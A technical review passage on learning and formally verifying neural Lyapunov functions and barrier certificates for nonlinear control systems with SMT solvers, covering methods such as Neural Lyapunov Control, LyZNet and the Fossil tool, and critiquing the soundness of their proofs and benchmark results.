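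If the relaxed query asks for V̇ ≥ τ, with a small τ > 0, instead of V̇ ≥ 0, an "unsat" result proves only that V̇ < τ. V may still rise slowly along a trajectory, and a second equilibrium, where V̇ = 0, would pass the check. By contrast, dReal's own δ makes the check stricter, because it widens the search for violations. For these systems, the paper therefore does not establish the Lyapunov conditions even outside the ball.

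The trouble with the fan may have come from its network's output weights, which are so small that V varies by less than 0.32 over the whole state space. At some states on the edge of the excluded ball, 0.1 from the origin, V is below 0.01. With δ = 0.01, dReal may therefore return "δ-sat" there even if V is positive. Multiplying the network's output by 100 would have removed this particular problem without weakening any condition.

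### How large the regions are

Chang and colleagues report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of LQR. They correctly define such a region as a sublevel set contained in the domain, but this set can be much smaller than the domain. The pendulum's network passed the check on a disc of radius 6, which has an area of 113. With the weights in the appendix, the largest sublevel set that fits in the disc has an area of about 10 and spans about 1.2 radians in angle and 10 radians per second in angular velocity.

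The true region of attraction is far larger, as one can show by hand. Let θ be the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity. With the learned controller u = −23.17θ − 6.80ω, the pendulum follows

θ̇ = ω, ω̇ = 19.6 sin θ − 618θ − 184ω.

The energy-like function E = ½ω² + 309θ² − 19.6(1 − cos θ) is positive away from the origin, and Ė = −184ω², so E decreases whenever ω ≠ 0. The pendulum cannot stay at rest at a nonzero angle, because the controller's torque always exceeds gravity's torque there. Every trajectory therefore converges to the origin.

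The system is this easy because its motor has no torque limit. At one radian the controller applies 23 newton-metres, while gravity exerts at most 0.74. Joint training makes such solutions likely because the Lyapunov risk does not penalise strong controllers.

In their comparison with sum-of-squares (SOS) polynomials, Chang and colleagues report that the SOS function for the pendulum passed dReal's complete check, but that many trajectories starting in its region escape. These results cannot both be true for the same controller if the region is a sublevel set inside the checked domain. Probably either the plotted region extends beyond that domain or the simulations used a different controller.

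The LQR baseline also needs a precise definition. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties* (2023) uses the largest sublevel set of the LQR function that lies inside the domain and satisfies V̇ ≤ −κ‖x‖² throughout, for a fixed κ > 0. The baseline must therefore meet the same kind of requirement as the network.

### An independent rerun

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), one reviewer thought the experiments would be difficult to reproduce and asked how often the method fails. One difficulty remains in the appendix's equations for the ducted fan, where both control inputs are zero at the origin but the gravity term is not, so the origin is not an equilibrium. The second input presumably measures thrust relative to the amount needed to hover, but this isn't stated in the appendix.

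Wu and colleagues tested for failures by running the method with ten random seeds. In some runs, they also limited the pendulum's torque to 6 newton-metres. The table shows the area of the region of attraction, with failed runs counted as zero.

| Method on the pendulum | Mean time (s) | Success rate | Mean area | Largest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Lyapunov Control, no torque limit | 28 | 100% | 11 | 22 |
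| Neural Lyapunov Control, torque limit | 519 | 20% | 13 | 66 |
| LQR, torque limit | under 1 | succeeded | 14 | 14 |
| SOS, torque limit | under 1 | succeeded | 6 | 6 |

The running time without a torque limit matches the original report, and the mean area of 11 is close to the 10 calculated from the published weights. But the advantage over LQR disappears, in large part because the baselines differ. Chang and colleagues describe their LQR region as an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, an area of about 0.5, while Wu and colleagues obtained 14 with a different LQR controller. A percentage improvement over LQR therefore means little without the LQR settings.

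With the torque limit, which makes the problem harder, two of the ten runs succeeded, and one of them produced a region almost five times the size of LQR's. On path following, the method succeeded in every run on a disc of radius 1, with a mean region area of 0.5. On a disc of radius 1.5, it succeeded in 80% of runs, with a mean area of 1.4. The LQR region had an area of 1.02, and the SOS region had an area of 1.8.

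The method failed on two larger systems, a pole balanced on a cart with four state variables and a planar drone with six. The time limits were two hours for the first and 24 hours for the second. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to dReal, which became extremely slow after some iterations. In one run on the drone, it completed 394 checks in 24 hours. On the ducted fan, which is also a planar aircraft with six state variables, dReal needed only 51 seconds in total, though with relaxed conditions. Wu and colleagues were presenting a competing method and had little reason to tune Neural Lyapunov Control, but Abate and colleagues also found that it timed out on small polynomial systems.

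### Unknown dynamics

All of these proofs assume a known vector field f. In his *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, El Mabsout (2022) suggests that the solver's check might not change how often real systems fail, because models always differ from the machines they describe. Chang and Gao (2021) dropped the model in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* and estimated regions of attraction from samples, without a solver's proof.

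Zhou, Quartz and colleagues, in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, kept the solver and added the model error to the query. Their 2022 method first trains a network φ with 100 to 200 hidden neurons to imitate f. A second network, with six hidden neurons, represents V. The controller has the form C tanh(kx + b), which respects a limit on the control input. dReal then works with φ and searches for states where V ≤ 0 or

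∇V · φ ≥ −β,

so V must decrease along the learned dynamics at a rate greater than β.

To see how large β has to be, let d be the largest distance from any state and input to the nearest sample, and α the largest error of φ at a sample. Between samples, f and φ can change by at most K_f·d and K_φ·d, where K_f and K_φ are bounds on how fast they vary. Therefore

‖f − φ‖ ≤ (K_f + K_φ)d + α.

If the norm of V's gradient is at most M, the true V̇ exceeds the V̇ computed from φ by at most M times this error. An "unsat" result therefore proves V̇ < 0 for the real system if β is at least M times the error.

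For the van der Pol oscillator, Zhou and colleagues report K_f = 3.46, K_φ = 5.20, d = 0.0005, α = 0.0085 and M = 1.249. These values require a margin of 0.016, and they use β = 0.02. However, they trained φ on nine million samples from a square of side 3, which is too few for this d, because discs of radius 0.0005 around all the samples would cover at most 79% of the square. If the samples formed a regular grid, d would be about 0.0007 and the required margin 0.018, which is still below β, so the proof would hold. But they describe the samples as independent and random, in which case gaps of about 0.002 are likely and β would have to exceed 0.03.

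The margin also means that even an exact solver must exclude a ball around the equilibrium, because V̇ tends to zero there and cannot stay below −β. For the oscillator, ε is 0.2, so by the formula in the query the ball has a radius of about 0.45, in a domain of radius 1.2. Zhou and colleagues handle this ball by assuming that the linear approximation of f at the origin is known and that the ball lies inside a region of attraction that LQR guarantees.

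They tested three systems, each with two state variables. Wu and colleagues also reran this method. On the pendulum with limited torque, it took 821 seconds on average and succeeded in 30% of runs, and on path following it took 925 seconds and succeeded in 10%. For a fixed d, the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states and inputs, so larger systems would be difficult even with a much faster solver.

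### Switched systems

A switched system changes between several vector fields, called modes, as a car does when it changes gear. It can be unstable even if every mode is stable, because switching at the wrong moments can push the state outwards. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, train one network Vᵢ for each mode i. Each must satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for its own mode. Wherever the system may switch from mode i to mode j, they also require

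Vⱼ(x) < Vᵢ(x).

The value of the active function then decreases between switches and at each switch. If the system could switch in both directions at the same state, the two inequalities would contradict each other, so the switching regions must not overlap.

dReal searches for a state that violates any of these conditions in any mode. Huang and colleagues build in Vᵢ(0) = 0 by subtracting the network's value at the origin, but they still exclude a ball of radius 0.15 or 0.5. Each of their four examples has only two state variables and two or three modes. One is a pendulum with two levels of damping. Another is a pair of linear modes that is unstable under arbitrary switching but passes the check when switching is possible only in two small boxes. The paper gives neither network sizes nor run times, so it offers no evidence about larger systems.

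Its theorem is also too strong. Huang and colleagues state that every trajectory that starts in the domain ends up in the excluded ball. But the first mode of their last example is ẋ = −x + 2x²y, ẏ = −y. This system also appears in the comparison of polynomial networks, and its trajectory from (2, 1) goes to infinity. That state lies well inside their domain of radius 3, and their switching rule allows the system to stay in the first mode throughout. The theorem becomes correct if the system must start in a state where the active function is at most c, for some level c such that, for every mode i, the sublevel set Vᵢ ≤ c contains the excluded ball and lies inside the domain.

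## Closing the gap at the equilibrium: LyZNet and a levitated ball

Excluding a ball around the equilibrium lets dReal return "unsat", but the equilibrium may still be unstable. For example, ẋ = 0.01x − x³ with V = x² gives V̇ = 2x²(0.01 − x²). For |x| ≥ 0.2, V̇ is at most −0.0024, so a query that excludes |x| < 0.2 has no solution. Yet the origin is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to 0.1 or −0.1.

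Other kinds of verifier have the same problem. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses mixed-integer optimisation instead of an SMT solver, and it also excludes a neighbourhood of the origin. Under further conditions, such a proof gives practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up near the equilibrium, but not asymptotic stability. Shrinking the excluded neighbourhood reduces the gap, but closing it requires a separate argument for the states inside.

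### An inequality with slack at the origin

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *LyZNet*, describe a Python tool that supplies this argument and still uses dReal. It starts by splitting the vector field into a linear part and a remainder, f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at the origin. The tool requires every eigenvalue of A to have a negative real part, which makes nearby trajectories converge exponentially. For any positive definite matrix Q, the linear equation

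PA + AᵀP = −Q

then has exactly one solution P, and P is positive definite too. The candidate near the origin is V_P = xᵀPx, with

V̇_P = −xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. So it is enough to show that 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for some r slightly below λ. Both sides are zero at the origin, which makes dReal report a counterexample near it even if the inequality holds.

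Liu and colleagues avoid this by bounding the derivative of g instead of g itself. Let Dg be the matrix of g's partial derivatives, which is zero at the origin. By the mean value theorem, g(x) equals the average of Dg over the line segment from 0 to x, multiplied by x. So 2xᵀPg(x) is at most ‖x‖² times the largest value of 2‖P·Dg‖ on that segment, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. Now ‖x‖² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

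2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r.

At the origin this inequality becomes 0 ≤ r, which leaves a margin for dReal's tolerance. The sublevel sets of V_P are ellipsoids around the origin, so they contain the segment from the origin to each of their points. It is therefore enough for the tool to check the inequality at every state in an ellipsoid, and it searches for the largest ellipsoid that passes.

The system ẋ = −x + x³ has equilibria at 0 and ±1, and its true region of attraction is |x| < 1. With A = −1 and P = 1, the Lyapunov equation gives Q = 2. The remainder is g = x³, so Dg = 3x² and the condition becomes 6x² ≤ r with r just below 2, which holds for |x| up to about 0.577. A tolerance of δ = 0.001 changes only the fourth decimal of this bound. In the original inequality, the same tolerance would produce spurious counterexamples up to about 0.022 from the origin.

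The derivative bound is much stricter than necessary here, since the original inequality, 2x⁴ ≤ rx², holds almost up to |x| = 1. The difference arises because Dg at the end of the segment is three times its average along the segment.

Sometimes the local condition alone is enough. For a pendulum with a linear controller, Liu and colleagues report that dReal verified the condition on the whole plane within a millisecond. A hand calculation confirms this. With Q the identity matrix, 2‖P·Dg‖ is about 0.488 · |cos θ − 1|, which never exceeds 0.976 and so stays below r = 0.9999. The pendulum is a common benchmark for neural Lyapunov functions, but it doesn't need a network with these settings.

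The reversed van der Pol oscillator, with ẋ = −y and ẏ = x + (x² − 1)y, is more typical. With Q again the identity, the condition certifies an ellipse that extends about 0.49 from the origin in x and 0.60 in y. The closed orbit around the true region reaches about 2 in x and 2.7 in y.

Two related papers adapt the same idea. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) linearises systems with random noise and solves a stochastic version of the equation for P. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) goes one derivative higher, bounding the second derivatives of an error term to limit the error to a multiple of ‖x‖².

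### Extending the proof outwards

Once an ellipsoid is known to be a region of attraction, a function used farther out only has to bring trajectories into it. Suppose the ellipsoid is V_P ≤ c, and let W be any differentiable function, such as a trained network. LyZNet looks for two levels c₁ < c₂ and asks dReal to prove three statements about the domain X:

- wherever c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂, Ẇ(x) ≤ −ε for some fixed ε > 0,
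- wherever W(x) ≤ c₁, V_P(x) ≤ c,
- the set W(x) ≤ c₂ does not touch the boundary of X.

A trajectory that starts in the set W ≤ c₂ cannot leave it, and W falls by at least ε per unit of time until it reaches c₁, which takes at most (c₂ − c₁)/ε time units. By then the trajectory is in the ellipsoid, where convergence follows from V_P.

None of these statements requires W to be zero at the origin, positive elsewhere or decreasing near the equilibrium. A nonzero V(0) would not disqualify the networks that Chang and colleagues trained. The condition Ẇ ≤ −ε also keeps Ẇ away from zero throughout the shell it covers, so dReal can prove it if ε is well above δ.

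LyZNet applies the argument twice, first with V_P itself as W and then with the network. The first application often shows that trajectories from a larger ellipsoid reach the original one. For ẋ = −x + x³, it extends the certified interval to almost the full region of attraction, because V̇_P = −2x²(1 − x²) is at most −0.01 from |x| = 0.577 up to about 0.997. In two or more dimensions, the true region is rarely an ellipsoid, and a network can follow its shape more closely.

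### Training on Zubov's equation

The Lyapunov conditions are inequalities with many solutions, most of which certify only part of the true region of attraction. Training on them also requires choosing a domain inside that region before its boundary is known. LyZNet instead trains the network on an equation whose solution determines that boundary.

For each starting state, let V(x) be the integral of ‖x(t)‖² along the trajectory from x. The integral is finite if the trajectory converges to the origin and infinite if it does not, and V grows without limit towards the edge of the region. A network cannot represent infinite values, so one compresses them, for instance with W = 1 − e^(−αV) for some α > 0. Since V̇ = −‖x‖², the chain rule gives

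Ẇ = −α‖x‖²(1 − W).

This is a form of Zubov's equation. Its solution is 0 at the origin, rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, and can be set to 1 everywhere beyond it. The training domain can therefore extend past the region.

In *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) solve the equation for ẋ = −x + x³ and obtain W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2). Setting α = 2 gives W = x², and W < 1 exactly when |x| < 1, which is the region of attraction. The quadratic function from the local step therefore already describes the whole region for this system.

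For harder systems, LyZNet compresses V to tanh(αV) and trains a tanh network with two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The loss has three parts: the squared error in Zubov's equation at 300,000 random states, the error in the boundary values, and the difference from simulated values of W. Training does not have to solve the equation exactly, because dReal afterwards checks only the inequalities. LyZNet trains once, without a CEGIS loop, and then searches for the largest levels that pass.

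The factor 1 − W causes the original difficulty again near the edge of the region, where Ẇ tends to zero and a small error in the network can make it positive. The verified level c₂ therefore stays below 1. It is 0.871 for the van der Pol oscillator, 0.642 for a stiffer version of it and 0.740 for a model of two coupled generators. At the edge, however, the failure only shrinks the certified region and does not undermine the proof of convergence.

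### Regions and run times

The table compares the certified regions with those from sum-of-squares polynomials of degree 6, as percentages of the true region. In the stiffer oscillator, the damping term (x² − 1)y has a coefficient of μ = 3 instead of 1. All times are from a 2020 laptop with four cores and no GPU.

| System | Network | Sum of squares | Training (s) | Verification (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
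| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 94.78% | 94.10% | 494 | 973 |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 85.21% | 70.93% | 502 | 442 |
| Two generators | 82.34% | 18.53% | 473 | 3,375 |

For μ = 1, the network's advantage is less than one percentage point, which hardly justifies 16 minutes of verification, but at μ = 3 the advantage is meaningful. It is largest for the generator model, but that model's equations contain a sine, and the sum-of-squares method needs polynomials. Liu and colleagues therefore gave that method a Taylor expansion of the system, which probably accounts for part of the difference. They tried higher degrees without improvement. In the 2023 paper, a second set of runs changed each of the network's percentages by less than one point.

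All three systems have only two state variables. Liu and colleagues chose a network small enough for dReal to verify, and they found that three hidden layers of up to ten neurons also worked well.

### Splitting a large system

For larger systems, LyZNet can check small parts separately. Its main test case has ten variables, grouped into five pairs. Each pair follows the same stable linear system, and four of the five also have an added term equal to 0.1 times the square of a variable from another pair.

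We can work out the principle by hand. Let M be the largest distance of any pair from its own origin. Without the push, each pair's distance shrinks at a rate equal to that distance. The push adds at most 0.1M², so M decreases as long as M > 0.1M², which means M < 10. We consider one pair at a time and use only a bound on the others, so no step involves ten variables at once.

On the box [−10, 10]¹⁰, dReal did not finish the query with all ten variables together in 12 hours. When the system was split into pairs of variables, the check took 2 seconds and certified a distance of about 5 for each pair. That is half of what the hand argument gives, because the derivative of a square is twice the ideal size for the derivative bound. Splitting the system into ten single variables took 23 seconds and certified the box [−5, 5]¹⁰.

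These results use quadratic functions. Liu and colleagues also verified a small one-layer network on this system in 356 seconds, but its region was smaller than the quadratic function's. The origin cannot be globally stable, although they remark in the 2023 paper that it is. The state (−50, 25, −200, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 25, 50) makes the right-hand sides of all ten equations zero, so it is a second equilibrium, and a trajectory that starts there stays there.

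Networks did help on a chain of ten different van der Pol oscillators with 20 variables in total. Liu and colleagues trained one network per oscillator, then verified the regions with the coupling included. Training took about 7.6 hours and verification 13 hours. They plot the regions for two of the ten oscillators, and both are larger than the sum-of-squares regions. The coupling coefficients were all below 0.1 in magnitude, and each oscillator had at most two. Strong coupling would be harder because each oscillator would have to tolerate a larger disturbance from the others.

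### Equilibria that attract too slowly

The local step fails if trajectories converge more slowly than exponentially. For ẋ = −x³ the linear part is A = 0, and PA + AᵀP = −Q has no solution. The origin is still stable, because V = x² gives V̇ = −2x⁴.

LyZNet's lead author removes this restriction for many such systems. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, replaces the linear part by the leading homogeneous part of f, whose terms all scale with the same power d of the distance from the origin. The method first finds a Lyapunov function V_p for this part alone. The full candidate is

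H(x) = V_p(x) · e^(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is a tanh network. The exponential is always positive and equals 1 at the origin. H is therefore positive away from the origin for any weights, and close to the origin it behaves like V_p.

To check that H decreases, one divides Ḣ by H and by ‖x‖^(d−1), both of which are positive away from the origin. For ẋ = −x³ with V_p = x² and N constant, the result is

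−2x⁴/(x² · x²) = −2

at every x ≠ 0. The quantity that tended to zero now has a constant margin. In general, Liu proves the inequality in a small ball from explicit bounds on the network's slope and on the rest of f, and uses dReal outside it.

One of the test systems has only cubic and higher terms, and its cubic part has no polynomial Lyapunov function. dReal verified a region for it in 346 seconds with 48 parallel jobs. dReal took 1,045 seconds on the generator model, while a verifier that computes bounds layer by layer on a GPU took 20. For the ten-variable system, Liu tested about a million random states. Half of them lay in the proposed region, and all of those passed. Liu does not count this as a proof and says such systems remain difficult for both kinds of verifier.

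### A network that is positive by construction

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, use a single function inside and outside the ball:

V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a network with one hidden layer of 512 tanh neurons. V is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere for any weights, as long as P is positive definite, so dReal only has to check V̇.

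They also choose P so that V̇ is negative near the origin. There, φ(x) − φ(0) is approximately w·x, where w is the network's gradient at the origin, so the squared term contributes xᵀwwᵀx. Setting P = αP₁ − wwᵀ, with α large enough to keep P positive definite, cancels this contribution and leaves αxᵀP₁x. Here P₁ solves the local step's equation with Q the identity, so V̇ is −α‖x‖² plus smaller terms. They use the network's weights and bounds on the derivatives of f to derive a radius within which the smaller terms cannot change the sign of V̇. Like LyZNet, the method needs a linear part that converges exponentially.

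In the experiments, the excluded ball has a radius of 10⁻⁴. V̇ at its edge is about −α · 10⁻⁸, and δ is about 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ for the van der Pol example, so dReal is certain to accept the states there only if α is above roughly 12. Large weights make an α that high likely, because the required α grows with the weights.

Training maximises the number of grid points in the estimated region, and dReal then checks a small square around each point. If a square fails the check, the method discards its grid point and all points with a higher V. But the theorem that justifies the region does not require the sublevel set to stay inside the domain, so a trajectory may leave the domain while V is still decreasing, as in the earlier van der Pol example on a tall, narrow box. A query like LyZNet's third statement would fix this.

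Both test systems have two variables. In plots, the network's regions are larger than those of two quadratic functions, but the paper doesn't report areas or run times.

### A levitated ball

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) train a controller for an iron ball that hangs below an electromagnet. The magnet's pull has to balance gravity, and without control the ball either falls or jumps to the magnet. The state variables are the magnetic flux in the coil, the air gap and the ball's momentum, and the controller sets the voltage. The target gap is 7 mm, and the domain allows deviations of up to 1.5 mm.

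Hu and colleagues don't know the coefficients of the equations, but they assume they know which functions can appear in the equations. For the ball, the six possible functions are the three states, the voltage and two products. If the measurements are exact, including those of the rates of change, 50 samples are more than enough to determine every coefficient. Zhou and colleagues, who did not assume they knew the possible functions, used millions of samples.

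The controller and V each have one hidden layer of 80 tanh neurons. Subtracting each network's value at the origin makes both exactly zero there, and a final tanh keeps the voltage within 2 volts of its resting value. Hu and colleagues also rescale each variable to the range from −1 to 1. Most counterexamples come from gradient search and from a swarm of 1,000 moving test points, which need much less computation than a solver. dReal runs only when these searches find no more counterexamples.

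With δ = 10⁻⁴, dReal proved the Lyapunov conditions on the rescaled cube outside a ball of radius 0.04. Inside the ball a quadratic function zᵀPz takes over, where z is the rescaled state. Its derivative satisfies

V̇ ≤ −(q − K‖z‖)‖z‖²,

where q comes from the linear part and K from a bound on the second derivatives of the closed loop. It is negative for 0 < ‖z‖ < q/K. The excluded ball must also fit into an ellipsoid of the quadratic function that lies within this distance, which limits its radius to 0.0617. Since 0.04 is smaller, Hu and colleagues conclude that every trajectory starting in a sublevel set of V inside the cube converges to the target.

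The same method stabilised the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, with an excluded radius of 0.1 and a limit of 0.83. For a pendulum with errors of up to 0.01 in the measured rates of change, the radius was 0.05 and the limit was 0.21. With such errors, the conditions must hold for every model consistent with the data. The assumed bound on the total error grows with the number of samples, so more data makes the proof harder, but it still succeeded with 1,000 samples.

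The argument inside the ball is incomplete for two reasons. Hu and colleagues estimate the second derivatives by taking the largest value at many sampled states, so they could miss a higher value between samples. They also sample only the excluded ball, but a trajectory in it can move out as far as the edge of the surrounding ellipsoid, so the bound must hold there too. Using dReal to check LyZNet's condition 2‖P·Dg(z)‖ ≤ r on the whole ellipsoid would address both problems. This check should be feasible because the closed loop is an explicit formula in three variables.

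## Fossil: one tool with three solvers

Fossil, a tool from the University of Oxford, runs the full CEGIS loop on whatever system the user supplies, whereas LyZNet trains a network once and then checks it. *FOSSIL* (2021) introduced the first version. Edwards and colleagues presented version 2.0 in 2023 and followed it with a journal article in 2025. The verifier can be Z3, cvc5 or dReal.

The user writes a short configuration file with the equations, the domain, the number of samples, the network's layers and activations, and the solver. Fossil returns "yes" if it has found a proof, and can also print the function. A "no" means only that the search failed.

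### Four components

The learner trains the network in PyTorch. The translator unrolls it into V and V̇ and rounds the coefficients. The verifier passes the falsification query to the solver, and the consolidator turns each counterexample into a batch of new samples.

For systems with a control input, the learner trains the controller at the same time. Its loss then also includes the cosine of the angle between each sampled state and the velocity f(x) there, which is lowest when the velocity points straight at the origin. In the framework paper for version 2.0, Edwards and colleagues ran six control benchmarks ten times each with and without this term. It raised the number of successful runs from 48 to 58 out of 60.

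An earlier experiment shows why the form of the coefficients matters. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) ran SOSTOOLS on eight benchmarks and gave the five candidate polynomial certificates it produced to Z3. Z3 proved one, refuted another and ran out of time on the other three, whose coefficients had many decimals and very different sizes. Rounding these coefficients did not help enough.

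A solver returns one state at a time, and getting a second counterexample means excluding the first and solving the whole query again. So the consolidator scatters random points around the first counterexample, as Abate and colleagues did, and also moves them along the gradient of V or V̇ towards larger violations, which takes PyTorch almost no time. But larger violations are not always more informative, as the two-neuron example showed.

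Peruffo and colleagues credit the loop with greatly reducing the data needed. For a model of an aircraft that steers around an obstacle, they needed 500 samples and 20 seconds of training, while an earlier method that sampled the space uniformly needed 2.1 million samples and 53 minutes. But their loop ended in its first round on this benchmark, so it never used a counterexample. The comparison shows that the large sample was unnecessary, but it is little evidence for the value of counterexamples.

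### Two versions of the same equations

In the Python interface, the user defines the vector field twice, as f_torch, which works on tables of sampled numbers, and as f_smt, which works on the solver's symbolic variables. Edwards and colleagues explain in the journal account that both are necessary because PyTorch and the solvers differ. The two definitions look the same for a polynomial system, but a pendulum needs PyTorch's sine in f_torch and the solver's sine in f_smt. On the command line, the user types the equations only once.

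A mistake in f_torch alone can waste time but cannot cause a false proof. The learner trains for the wrong system, and the verifier rejects its candidates. The learner then evaluates the returned counterexamples with the wrong equations, so they may appear to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, in which case the loop makes no progress.

A mistake in f_smt can lead the verifier to certify an unstable system. Suppose the system is ẋ = x, whose trajectories all move away from the origin, and the user types −x in f_smt. For V = wx² with any w > 0, the verifier computes V̇ = −2wx² and returns "unsat", which proves stability for ẋ = −x but not for the real system. The only warning comes from training, where V̇ = 2wx² is positive at every sample and the loss stays high. Comparing f_smt with the function used in training at a few random states would also catch the mismatch. If the user makes the same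 mistake in both functions, neither the loss nor the comparison reveals it.

### Which solver can be used

Z3 works only when both the network and the vector field are polynomial, so a single sine in the equations or a single tanh layer rules it out. dReal accepts non-polynomial functions in either one, as does cvc5, which Fossil added in version 2.0.

cvc5 is an exact alternative to Z3 for polynomial queries. It has no complete method for queries with sines or exponentials, so it may stop without an answer. dReal handles these functions more routinely but requires a domain that excludes a region around the equilibrium. The README for oxford-oxcav's *FOSSIL* recommends dReal.

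A user who wants to keep Z3 available can still use a deep network. Peruffo and colleagues found that depth made training more robust, but stacked polynomial layers raise the degree quickly, so they alternated them with linear layers, which leave the degree unchanged. One of their networks has three layers of ten neurons. Only the middle layer is nonlinear, with powers up to three, so the unrolled formula is a cubic.

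### Barrier functions

Fossil also proves safety, meaning that no trajectory from a given initial set ever enters a given unsafe set. The loop stays the same, but the network is now a barrier function B with other conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in the initial set,
- B(x) > 0 in the unsafe set,
- Ḃ(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

A trajectory would have to cross from B ≤ 0 to B > 0 to become unsafe, and the third condition prevents this. The system does not need an equilibrium.

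The inequality in the third condition must be strict. Version 2.0 uses the strict form, but Peruffo and colleagues required only Ḃ ≤ 0, which is too weak. For example, if ẋ = 1, B = x³, the initial state is −1 and the unsafe state is 1, all their conditions hold, because B is zero only at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² is also zero. Yet the trajectory reaches the unsafe state after two time units. A trained network is unlikely to have a gradient of exactly zero where B = 0, but a proof should not depend on that.

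The third condition is also the hardest to train for and to check. A random sample almost never satisfies B = 0 exactly, so the learner uses a band of states where B is close to zero. When Peruffo and colleagues penalised positive Ḃ at samples in the band, training moved the band to where there were no samples. They then rewarded negative Ḃ at samples in the band, so that keeping such samples there lowered the loss.

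The third condition is hard for the solver to check because B = 0 describes a thin, curved surface. Peruffo and colleagues check the other two conditions first and turn to the third only if both hold. If the solver times out, they replace B = 0 with |B| < 0.05. This query is easier, but it can return spurious counterexamples.

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions and Barrier Certificates*, by Edwards, Abate and colleagues, shows a barrier function that the first version of Fossil found for a polynomial system with non-convex initial and unsafe sets. The network had two layers of 20 sigmoid neurons, and the loop took two rounds and 60 seconds. Version 2.0 covers seven properties, including combinations such as reaching a goal set while avoiding an unsafe one. Some of them require two networks.

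### Ten seeds per benchmark

Training starts from random weights, so one successful run is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. Edwards and colleagues ran each of 17 benchmarks with ten random seeds. They counted a run as failed if it had not succeeded after 25 rounds, or after 100 for two of the properties that need two networks. Of the 170 runs, 163 succeeded. The table shows seven of the benchmarks, with times for successful runs only.

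| Property | State variables | Network | Minimum (s) | Mean (s) | Maximum (s) | Share spent verifying | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 3 | 10 square | 0.18 | 0.45 | 1.23 | nearly all | 100% |
| Stability, with controller | 2 | 5 square | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 92% | 100% |
| Given region of attraction, with controller | 3 | 8 square | 1.31 | 42.27 | 312.12 | over 99% | 100% |
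| Safety | 8 | 10 linear | 31.36 | 124.29 | 172.47 | 75% | 70% |
| Safety, with controller | 3 | 15 tanh | 1.65 | 12.31 | 53.94 | 81% | 90% |
| Reach a set and stay, avoiding another | 3 | 16 square | 5.09 | 28.82 | 86.50 | 99% | 100% |
| Safety, discrete time | 2 | 2 square | 0.36 | 0.62 | 1.26 | 13% | 100% |

Verification took more than half of the mean time in 16 of the 17 benchmarks. In Neural Lyapunov Control, learning took longer than verification. Fossil's learner often needs only a fraction of a second, so a faster optimiser would hardly help.

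The times also vary a lot between seeds. On the region-of-attraction benchmark, the slowest run took 240 times as long as the fastest, although learning never took more than 0.04 seconds. Nearly all of this variation is in solver time, which depends on which candidates training produces and how many rounds they take.

Some of the benchmarks are easy, such as the planar system from the two-neuron example, which the framework paper checks up to a radius of 1. Within that radius, y − 1 is never positive, so x² + cy² is a Lyapunov function for every c > 0, and almost any training run will find one.

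The lowest success rate in the framework paper is 50%, for the system ẋ = −x + 2x²y, ẏ = −y. The task was to certify a region of attraction containing two separate discs, around (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The region must also exclude states whose trajectories go to infinity. Because such trajectories exist, no function can prove global stability for this system. Edwards and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that it has a global Lyapunov function, even a non-polynomial one.

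Edwards and colleagues also compared version 2.0 with version 1.0 on four benchmarks, using the same networks. For Lyapunov functions, reliability changed little. The mean time fell from 0.21 to 0.16 seconds on the planar system and from 11.7 to 5.6 seconds on a harder polynomial one, where both versions succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Results for barrier functions improved much more. On one benchmark, version 1.0 succeeded once in ten runs, after 100 seconds, while version 2.0 succeeded every time and took 7 seconds on average. On the other, the success rate rose from 50% to 100%, and the mean time fell from 102 to 29 seconds. They attribute the gains to a better loss, better communication between the components and leaner code, but did not measure these effects separately.

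### The eight-dimensional example

In the journal account, Edwards and colleagues name eight as the highest dimension in their results and blame the solvers for the limit. The eight-dimensional safety benchmark is much easier than its dimension suggests, however, because both the system and the network are linear. In the framework paper's list of benchmarks, each variable is the derivative of the one before it, and the last equation is

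ẋ₇ = −576x₀ − 2400x₁ − 4180x₂ − 3980x₃ − 2273x₄ − 800x₅ − 170x₆ − 20x₇.

All coordinates lie between 0.9 and 1.1 in the initial set and between −2.2 and −1.8 in the unsafe set. A barrier function can be found by hand. Let

z = 576x₀ + 1824x₁ + 2356x₂ + 1624x₃ + 649x₄ + 151x₅ + 19x₆ + x₇.

Differentiating z and substituting the equations gives ż = −z, so z decays to zero and never changes sign. Since z is at least 6480 in the initial set and at most −12,960 in the unsafe set, no trajectory can go from one to the other. In the form Fossil looks for, B = −z − 7200 satisfies all three conditions on the whole space.

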